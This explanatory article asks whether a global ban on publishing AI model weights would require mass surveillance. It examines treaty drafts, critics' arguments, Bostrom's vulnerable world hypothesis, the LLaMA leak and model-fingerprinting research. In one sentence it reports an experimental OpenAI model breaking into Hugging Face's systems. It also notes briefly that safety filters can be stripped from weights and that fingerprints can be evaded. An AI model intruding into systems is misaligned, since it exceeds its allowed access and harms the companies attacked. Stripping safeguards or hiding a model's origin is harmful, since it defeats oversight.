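# Would a global ban on publishing AI model weights require mass surveillance?

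## What would a ban on publishing model weights forbid?

A ban on publishing model weights would stop AI developers from releasing their most powerful models as files that anyone can download. Some advocates of international limits on AI favour such a ban. Critics answer that files are easy to copy, and that stopping the copying would mean monitoring hosting sites, networks and private computers. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the ban forbids, and "ban" could mean several different rules.

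Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An automated process adjusts them over a huge number of small steps until the model performs well, and the finished model's abilities depend on them. On disk, weights are ordinary files. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model.

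Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. The provider can read prompts, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes its weights gives up those powers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can download and modify; some need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. The ability to modify a model is as important as access to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, warns that attackers who obtained a model's weights could remove its safety filters and train it further, making it more dangerous. Anyone who downloads published weights can do the same without having to steal them.

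After publishing a model's weights, a developer can take the files off its website, but copies on other people's disks keep working, and the developer has no way to find, correct or disable them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that because developers lose control at publication, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place with so few actors that a government can supervise them without watching the public.

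### Five acts and five enforcement points

A ban might forbid any of five acts: training a model, publishing its weights, hosting copies or passing them on, possessing a copy, and running one. A government could enforce it at any of five points: the developer, the hosting platform, chips and data centres, the network, and the personal device.

| Act | Enforcement point | Whom the enforcer has to watch |
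|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Chips and data centres; the developer | Owners and renters of large computing clusters |
| Publishing its weights | The developer; the hosting platform | Companies that train models above the ban's threshold |
| Hosting or passing on copies | The hosting platform; the network | Everyone who uploads to a platform; on the network, everyone whose traffic might carry a copy |
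| Possessing a copy | The personal device; data-centre storage | Anyone who owns a computer or a drive |
| Running a copy | Chips and data centres for large models; the personal device for small ones | Customers of computing providers; people at home |

A narrow publication ban covers one row of this table and applies to few people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Copying involves far more people. The same paper counts 8 million users in April 2025 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

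A hosting platform can still serve as a chokepoint, because one company runs it and already holds the files it would have to check. A peer-to-peer network has no central host. Its users send files directly to each other, so an enforcer who wants to catch weights in transit has to look at traffic in general. Possession may leave no sign outside the owner's machine. Inspecting everyone's traffic or files without prior suspicion is general monitoring, which is what the critics mean by mass surveillance.

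How easy it is to find people running a model depends on the model's size. A very large model needs a rack of specialised chips, and the owners of such racks are fairly easy to find, but a small one can run offline on a laptop, which is much harder to detect.

A state can also forbid an act without looking for violations. It could make possession of banned weights an offence and prosecute only when police find a copy during another investigation. Companies would mostly obey, but a determined individual would usually avoid being caught. The amount of surveillance a ban requires therefore depends on how many surviving copies lawmakers will tolerate, as well as on which acts they forbid.

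### What the treaty drafts cover

No global ban on publishing model weights is in force as of December 2026. China has drafted export rules and the United States debated controls of its own in 2026, but those are national measures. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

The multilateral text that governments produced that month is much looser. On 9 November the French presidency announced a joint call by governments and seven companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026) that the signatories support independent evaluations and better incident reporting, and that developers promised to plan ways to interrupt their models. The presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. Interruption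 mechanisms also make sense mainly for hosted models, since a developer cannot interrupt a copy that someone else runs on their own computer.

More detailed rules exist only as drafts, and most of the drafts regulate training. They measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the thresholds proposed for international agreements and found that they span four orders of magnitude. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and co-authors 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25.

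Scholefield and colleagues then recommend their own conditional AI safety treaty. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. Above it, developers would submit to audits of their models, security and internal governance. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that its development paused. Cloud computing companies would report how much computing their customers use and verify who those customers are, through know-your-customer checks.

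The recommendations contain no rule on publishing weights. The review covers weights as something developers must protect from theft, so the treaty, read literally, would require a company to secure its weights but still allow it to post them online. An institute might close part of this gap on its own authority, because it has to assess the risk of malicious use and could object to a model whose developer planned to release it. But the remedy is a pause in development, which does nothing about a model that is already finished and released. The proposal also has no provision for models released before the treaty or for personal hardware.

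MIRI's proposal is stricter and far more detailed. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues published a fuller draft in November 2025. Both versions aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and use the same three thresholds. Their main political difference is that a council of 15 states makes the decisions in the book's version, while the United States and China alone make them at first in the November version.

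| Threshold | What applies above it | Time for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Prohibition of post-training, the further training of an existing model | About 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition of all training | About two years |

Scher and colleagues give the first and last of these times, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. The 73-day figure is scaled in proportion. Under their draft, a developer who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code, data and an estimate of the total computing in advance. It could begin only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Some exceptions are possible for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

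These limits would in effect ban the publication of some models by making it unlawful to train them. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. Under their agreement, training a new model on that scale would ordinarily be unlawful, whatever the developer planned to do with it.

Below the ceiling, no article in the November draft forbids a developer to publish weights. The nearest provision is Article VIII, which bars states from assisting or sharing banned research, including by publishing or hosting it. The restricted categories cover training methods and the design and manufacture of AI chips, but not weights. A lawyer might argue that a model built with a banned method reveals part of that method, and the draft leaves such boundary questions to a technical body. An outright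 publication ban would still require a new provision, which under Article XIV could take effect as soon as the executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed on it.

The draft does mention open weights in an appendix on what governments could do now, which suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open-weight models and for testing them, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in mind. Such standards might eventually include limits on release, but the appendix doesn't offer wording for any.

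Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and expect many of them to be openly available when an agreement starts. They write that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", though they think governments could prevent large modifications. Their draft therefore treats any training of a model from before the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. People could still lawfully keep, copy and run old models.

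The draft allows sets of chips up to the capacity of 16 H100s to stay outside monitored facilities, and by the arithmetic above, such a set would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks. A group with roughly $500,000 of hardware could therefore carry out a prohibited modification of a published model without ever being inspected, though it would break the rules in the first week by passing the reporting threshold without declaring it. Scher and colleagues accept that undeclared chips could reach the reporting threshold, and rely on the long running time to make reaching the 10^24 ceiling impractical.

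Their tolerance of released models also depends on how capable they think those models are. They want governments to prevent anyone from training a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a system exists, they argue, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would take "more invasive measures". As of August 2025, they thought existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Released models have improved since. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a published model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, then by the draft's own reasoning governments would need controls that its articles do not yet contain.

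For now, the draft leaves personal hardware mostly alone. Its registry and inspections apply only to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a cluster at the threshold equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. MIRI says the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use. States would still make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, to prevent anyone from secretly assembling a large cluster from loose parts.

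The exemption may have to shrink. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might need to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. They also cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If a limit of 16 were right today and that trend continued, the equivalent limit would shrink to a single consumer PC in around four years.

The proposals would restrict the research that drives the trend, and the book's version even names training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". The alternative would be to monitor people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so".

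## Why do critics say such a ban needs surveillance?

The objection that a publication ban would lead to mass surveillance rests on three premises:

1. A ban fails unless it stops nearly every copy of the forbidden weights.
2. Governments can stop copies only by watching networks and personal devices.
3. That watching costs more liberty than the ban is worth.

A supporter of the ban has to reject at least one of these three claims. The first is easy to overlook, because its truth depends on what lawmakers want the ban to achieve. The best-known critics don't present the argument in quite this way, and most were writing about broader rules, chiefly licences for developing AI. They also give different reasons why surveillance would be needed, which affects how much of their case applies to a ban on publication alone.

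### From copying files to watching everyone

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning research and teaching group fast.ai, puts the objection most bluntly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that called for safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence for anyone developing one. The paper also suggested that it might be prudent not to open-source dangerous capabilities until developers could show a safe way to deploy them.

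Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that people will only use it well. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Howard thinks this would fail. People who want the full model could bribe or blackmail an insider, steal the files, or train their own, which he estimated in 2023 would cost roughly $100 million. Once a copy is out, passing it on costs nothing. He thinks limits on training would also fail, because volunteers could pool their gaming hardware over the internet, as they did for the science project Folding@home. He concludes that "global surveillance of all computers", together with the bombing of data centres, is the only way to ensure the compliance the white paper calls for.

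Howard supports this with a remark by Yo Shavit, a policy researcher who has studied how governments could use chips to verify compliance with rules on AI training. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively at the hardware level would mean policing citizens' use of their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that control would not work without such policing. But Shavit was describing exhaustive enforcement, and Howard's conclusion likewise depends on the word "ensure". Tax law and speed limits change what most people do even though governments enforce them far from exhaustively. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws the opposite conclusion about the same hardware. He thinks governments can enforce limits through specialised AI chips because only a handful of companies make them.

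Howard also doesn't distinguish between two steps that differ greatly in difficulty. Sending a file to a friend is trivial, but getting the first copy out of a company that guards it takes theft, bribery or blackmail. A publication ban stops the company from releasing that first copy itself. As long as nobody steals the weights, no copies circulate and the police have nothing to look for. After one successful theft, though, a government that still wants to suppress the model faces the problem Howard describes.

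His other objection doesn't depend on whether enforcement needs surveillance. He argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the few people with full access to the weights will have an enormous advantage over everyone who can use only the restricted service, and perhaps over governments too. He would rather regulate how people use models, hold them liable for harm and protect the places where harm could happen. For example, if benchtop DNA printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, securing them all would be a big job, but he thinks it would be a much smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

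### From cheaper training to watching more data centres

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry less about people copying a model than about others training an equivalent one. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they consider a system in which data centres report customers who use a large amount of computing. As training gets cheaper, more customers can afford to build a model of any given ability, so an enforcer has to watch more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation.

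They note that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. They also cite Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, which took 384 graphics chips and 60 days to train. They estimate that this cost under $1 million. The rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, give a range of $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the low end or a bulk discount. A great many organisations could afford even the higher figure. Scher and colleagues cite a steeper fall in training costs, of two-thirds a year, which would make a ban even harder to enforce.

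*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts a ban on open-weight models among "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They repeat that enforcement would grow harsher over time, and they also object that such policies are brittle, because a society that relies on nobody having the weights will be badly prepared if someone leaks them or a hostile group trains its own model. They favour resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the model, such as controls on dangerous biological materials and faster repair of vulnerable software.

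Narayanan and Kapoor also support the third premise by arguing that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They include belief in an AI catastrophe because forecasters' estimates of its probability are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. On this view, a government cannot justify surveillance by multiplying a guessed probability by a very large number of deaths.

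They concede, however, that if future AI turns out to be a superintelligence, nonproliferation is an appealing intervention and "possibly even a necessary one." Their disagreement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is therefore largely about what AI will become. The two sides are closer on enforcement than they appear, since Scher and colleagues also object to monitoring people's own computers.

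### Inspecting the glasses, or punishing the voyeur

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Samuel Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing but look like ordinary ones. If everyone could suddenly buy them, he sees three ways for society to respond: people could stop caring about privacy, they could adapt by wearing lead underwear and rebuilding their walls, or the state could ban or tightly regulate the glasses. The third response would take a "Leviathan", a very powerful government, to inspect people's glasses and punish violators. Hammond does not expect voluntary restraint to last, because each person gains by owning a pair whatever the others do. Everyone therefore ends up with the glasses, even if everyone would have preferred a world without them.

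The analogy fits weights that are already on people's computers, because a banned model looks like any other large file until someone examines it. It fits a publication ban less well, because the ban would apply while the developer still had the only copy, whereas the glasses in Hammond's story are everywhere before the state acts. A closer comparison would be a rule on the factory that makes the glasses. Inspectors would have to stop people in the street only if the factory had already shipped them.

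The analogy also omits a fourth response, which is to leave the glasses alone and prosecute people who spy on their neighbours. JP Schnapper-Casteras (2026), writing for the Atlantic Council, recommends this approach for AI. When American policymakers were considering measures in July 2026 that could have cut off access to Chinese open models, he urged regulators and prosecutors to "focus on conduct, not code". They could prosecute credential fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restrict prohibited entities' access to advanced chips, and decline to buy particular models for the government, without forbidding private companies to run weights that anyone can download.

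Schnapper-Casteras argues more from a ban's unclear boundaries and its harm to people who use open models than from surveillance. He asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or a version that an American startup improves and someone later hosts in Europe. He also cites a letter in which the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies reported that nearly half of the founders in one survey used open-weight models in their products. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, preliminary accounts suggest that the company investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work.

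A national ban on foreign models would be harder to enforce than a global ban on publication. Washington cannot stop a Chinese developer from posting weights, so it would have to act against Americans who download or use them, whereas a global agreement would bind the developer. The case for regulating what people do with models, rather than the models themselves, applies to both bans, but it is stronger for some harms than for others. The prospect of prison deters many fraudsters, and courts can make the rest compensate their victims. Neither remedy helps much against someone who plans to kill many people and does not care about being caught.

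### How many copies can a ban miss?

The first premise is false if the purpose is to slow down the most advanced AI work. A hobbyist with an illegal copy on a home computer does little to advance that work. A laboratory that secretly built its next system on banned weights would matter much more, but it has staff, investors and a great deal of hardware, so a government can investigate it without monitoring the public. Narayanan and Kapoor object that licensing would gain "a few years of time" at most, but that is roughly what many supporters of a slowdown are asking for. The bigger weakness of using a publication ban to slow AI is that closed developers could still train whatever they like. The ban would mainly hold back companies that build on other people's weights.

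Lawmakers might instead want to reduce common misuse, such as fraud and harassment. The harm from such misuse depends on how many people misuse the model and how often, so a ban could do a lot of good even if it failed to stop a fifth of them. Inconvenience alone would have some effect. In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people often do vastly less of something when they face barriers, "even highly solvable ones". His claim is about laws and systems in general, but it applies readily to model weights. If the large hosting sites removed a model and software companies stopped supporting it, a determined user could still find a copy and run it, but most people would use something legal.

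Misuse would probably fall less than overall use. People who want a model for fraud have more reason to put up with the trouble of getting one than people who want it to summarise documents, so people who misuse models would make up a larger share of the remaining users. A criminal with one hidden copy could also sell access to customers who would never have found the weights themselves, and models released before the ban could still write convincing scam emails. These are reasons to expect only a modest benefit, but no particular level of leakage would suddenly eliminate it.

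Denying a model to every would-be mass killer is far harder. Suppose that publishing a model would enable a million people to attempt a catastrophe, and that one in 10,000 of them would try, for an expected 100 attempts. If a ban cut the number of capable users to 10,000 and removed would-be attackers at the same rate as everyone else, one expected attempt would remain.

In practice, attackers would be more likely than ordinary users to keep their access, since someone planning mass murder will search harder and take more legal risks. If 20% of attackers kept access but only 1% of all users did, 20 expected attempts would remain. One in 500 of the remaining users would be an attacker, up from one in 10,000 before the ban.

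| Case | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success, if each attempt has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | Almost certain | 63% |
| Ban removes attackers at the same rate as other users | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| Ban leaves 20% of attackers with access | 20 | Almost certain | 18% |

The percentages assume the attackers act independently of each other. Even in the favourable case, a ban that stops 99% of users leaves a roughly two-in-three chance that somebody tries. To reduce that chance to 1%, the ban could leave only about 100 capable users out of the original million. Critics have suppression on this scale in mind, and it is hard to see how a government could achieve it for a widely copied file without inspecting private computers.

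The last column, by contrast, shows that if most attempts fail, a leaky ban reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 1%, or to 18% when the attackers are good at keeping access. So for this aim too, the first premise holds only if an attempt would probably succeed and a single success would be intolerable. A model would meet that condition if it reliably guided a novice through building a pandemic weapon, but not if it merely improved an incompetent attacker's odds.

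### Bostrom's case for preventive surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out the extreme case in detail, for technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes". Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, no government could have kept the secret or confiscated all the materials, and a small number of people would have destroyed many cities.

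Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

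He finds the usual remedies inadequate against a technology that lets such people act alone. Censorship is "at best a stopgap measure", because other researchers will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available, and threats of punishment don't deter these people. That leaves preventive policing, in which the state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

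Bostrom gives the example of a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. Encryption would offer no protection, because the authorities could see what people type. Building the system would take years and a black ball might arrive without warning, so he suggests that a state could develop the capability in advance and hold most of it in reserve.

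A published AI model that let any laptop owner kill millions would fit this description closely. Bostrom's reasoning would then support the first two premises of the objection, since every copy would matter and the state could stop copies only by watching individuals. He disagrees with Howard on the third premise, which treats the need for universal surveillance as a reason to give up on control. Bostrom presumes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would favour much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

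He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. At exactly one in a million, the million users in the invented example would be expected to make one attempt before the ban. If the ban removed attackers at the same rate as other users, the expected number would fall to 0.01, leaving a 1% chance of any attempt despite the leaks.

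Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of attackers would achieve much. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a hundred or a hundred thousand, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of a range spanning three to six powers. On the same assumption, however, cutting the number a hundredfold lowers it by two powers and removes between a third and two-thirds of the risk. A ban that some people evade could therefore be well worth having even in Bostrom's vulnerable world, although it would not make that world safe.

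He concedes that narrower measures can give partial protection. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. He also notes that a dangerous technology may at first require special equipment, so screening the few people who have it would give time to prepare other defences. A large AI model that runs only on a rack of expensive chips would allow that time, until someone made an equally capable model small enough to run on a laptop.

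### What Bostrom's critics dispute

Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general ability to withstand black balls would require. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and he does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. Some readers have still taken him to be recommending the Panopticon. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, a magazine article, presents him as arguing that invasive universal surveillance is the only defence against a global catastrophe.

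Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, think the danger lies in the reasoning itself, whatever its author intended. They distinguish threats, which are direct and close at hand, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A state that claims emergency powers against a threat can give them up when the threat passes, but a state that claims them against everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible has no obvious point at which to stop. They see Bostrom's "pervasive planetary surveillance" as the result. They also expect that a security elite in already powerful states would decide what humanity's safety requires.

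This criticism gives a reason to distrust promises that monitoring will stay narrow, though it doesn't show that the risk is small. For example, the draft treaty exempts household computers, but that exemption may have to shrink.

A different objection, made in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (Ćirković, 2025), is that repression can add people to the apocalyptic residual, the group of potential attackers. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, is persecuted herself, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that governments work against totalitarianism and radicalisation, and map future technologies so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

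Ćirković offers these proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and his main illustration is fictional, so the size of the effect is unknown. If universal monitoring did radicalise people, it would lose part of its benefit. But by Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the residual would raise the risk by only 5% or 10%, which an effective monitoring system could easily outweigh. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against a system that is both oppressive and easy to evade.

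Other writers question whether the world is so vulnerable. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom can answer that a few would be enough, but only if the technology is as easy to use as he supposes. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but also presents a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing stays as it is.

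Michael Nielsen adds that whether a simple recipe for mass destruction exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For instance, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Vaccines could therefore make the world less vulnerable without surveillance, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of defence. Such defences take time to build, and a temporary ban that doesn't stop every release might still provide some of that time.

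The third premise also depends on a world without the ban having less surveillance, and Hammond gives a reason to doubt this. He supports open-source AI as a check on monopoly, but warns that if dangerous abilities spread faster than defences, releasing everything could bring about sooner the surveillance state that advocates of open release fear. His example is the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. After nineteen terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, the United States passed the Patriot Act, started new surveillance programmes and made airport security much stricter. Hammond considers this an overreaction, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year. The security measures are still in place, although the fear has subsided.

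## What would it take to stop copies that are already circulating?

To suppress banned weights that have left the developer, an enforcer has to find the copies and recognise them. Recognising them is easier, because researchers can now identify most ordinary descendants of a model within minutes if they have the files. Finding the files is simple on public websites, but searching private cloud accounts, encrypted messages and people's own computers is far more intrusive.

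### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights is that of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan a week later, and that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. The link was a torrent, a small file that lets people download a larger one from each other. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, found the model "easily available" through a variety of torrents. Someone also submitted a request on Meta's GitHub page to add a torrent link there.

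Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended sharing models with researchers. The company also began asking websites to remove copies, and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March about llama-dl, a repository that it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. Meta's agent had reviewed a "representative number" of the repository's many forks, which are copies on the same site, and believed that all or most infringed to the same extent. GitHub then applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. One notice thus covered hundreds of repositories without anyone searching private data, though Meta's agent apparently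 had not checked them all.

Such letters could do little about the torrents, because no hosting company held those files. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in about 17 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. By the time Meta sent its letter about llama-dl, the link had been public for 17 days.

The leak is only weak evidence about what a government could do. Meta was a private company enforcing a licence, with no power to outlaw possession or search anyone's computer. It also published later Llama models for anyone to download, so it had little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the first one.

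### Recognising exact copies

A hosting company that wants to block a known file would normally use hash matching. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, often 64 characters long. The company computes the code of each uploaded file and compares it with a list of forbidden codes, so it doesn't need a copy of the banned weights. With a well-designed function, two different files practically never share a code, so false alarms are negligible.

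But changing a single number in the file changes the whole hash. People who work with open models make new versions all the time, for ordinary reasons. They train a model further on their own data, merge it with another model, or quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. These new versions, called derivatives, have different hashes from the original.

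The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models, in late July 2026. By early August someone else had published *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a version that stores each weight in roughly 2.5 bits instead of 4. An enforcer whose list contained only the hashes of Moonshot's files would have missed this version, and could not have added it to the list until somebody recognised it.

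Labels are not much help in stopping copies that are already circulating. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million model repositories and that over 60% of its models have no documented parent model. Naming the parent is optional, and the site doesn't verify what uploaders write.

### Recognising a model's descendants

Researchers have developed ways to fingerprint a model that still work after it has been modified, mostly to catch companies that pass off someone else's model as their own. Many of these methods compare weights directly. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, so two independently trained models end up with unrelated weights. Further training usually changes a model's weights only a little, so a modified copy stays close to the original.

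Muhammad Awais Bin Adil and Saad Aamir, two independent researchers, built their tool modelDNA on this principle. It samples the same positions in every model, so it needs to read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no relation, a quantised copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

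*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a few matrices from each model, after correcting for rearrangements that change the numbers but not the model's behaviour. The method still worked after further training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) measures the overall size of the numbers in each layer and compares how it varies from the first layer to the last. It reports that earlier methods, including AWM, often confuse two separately trained models from the same series with two unrelated models. That weakness matters little for a ban on copies, because the earlier methods recognise models that share a common base.

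Other tests need only a model's answers, so they also work on a model that runs on someone else's server. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspect model and its alleged parent the same random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. The suspect is judged to be a descendant if it agrees with the alleged parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated models.

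*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspect model descends from a developer's model. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The researchers run passages from the developer's training data through the suspect model and measure how well it predicts each one. If it predicts the later passages better, it probably descends from the developer's model, since an unrelated model's predictions should not depend on the order of the developer's training data.

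| Method | What the tester needs | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 known descendants; 107 unrelated pairs | Correct parent for all 13; no false alarms |
| Zeng and colleagues | The weights | 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs | All classified correctly, in under 30 seconds per comparison |
| Chen and colleagues | The weights | Over 110 pairs | Clearer separation of unrelated, same-series and shared-base models than earlier methods |
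| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | Over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% of flagged models were descendants; the test found 80–90% of descendants |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities and the developer's record of its training order | Over 40 descendants with 1 to 12 billion weights | In all but six cases, an unrelated model would match this well at most about once in 100 million tests |

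The weight-based results look better but come from small tests. The answer-based figures come from favourable conditions. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, 383 of 531 models were derivatives. Forbidden derivatives would be much rarer among models in general, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues add that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Their own method avoids this problem only if the developer hands over its training records, which an enforcer could get from a cooperative company but probably not from a hostile one.

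None of the weight-based methods can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers. The new model may have learned the same skills without inheriting any weights. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a ban covers distillation. People may also disguise a model. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers once thought robust, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against anyone trying to hide a model's origin.

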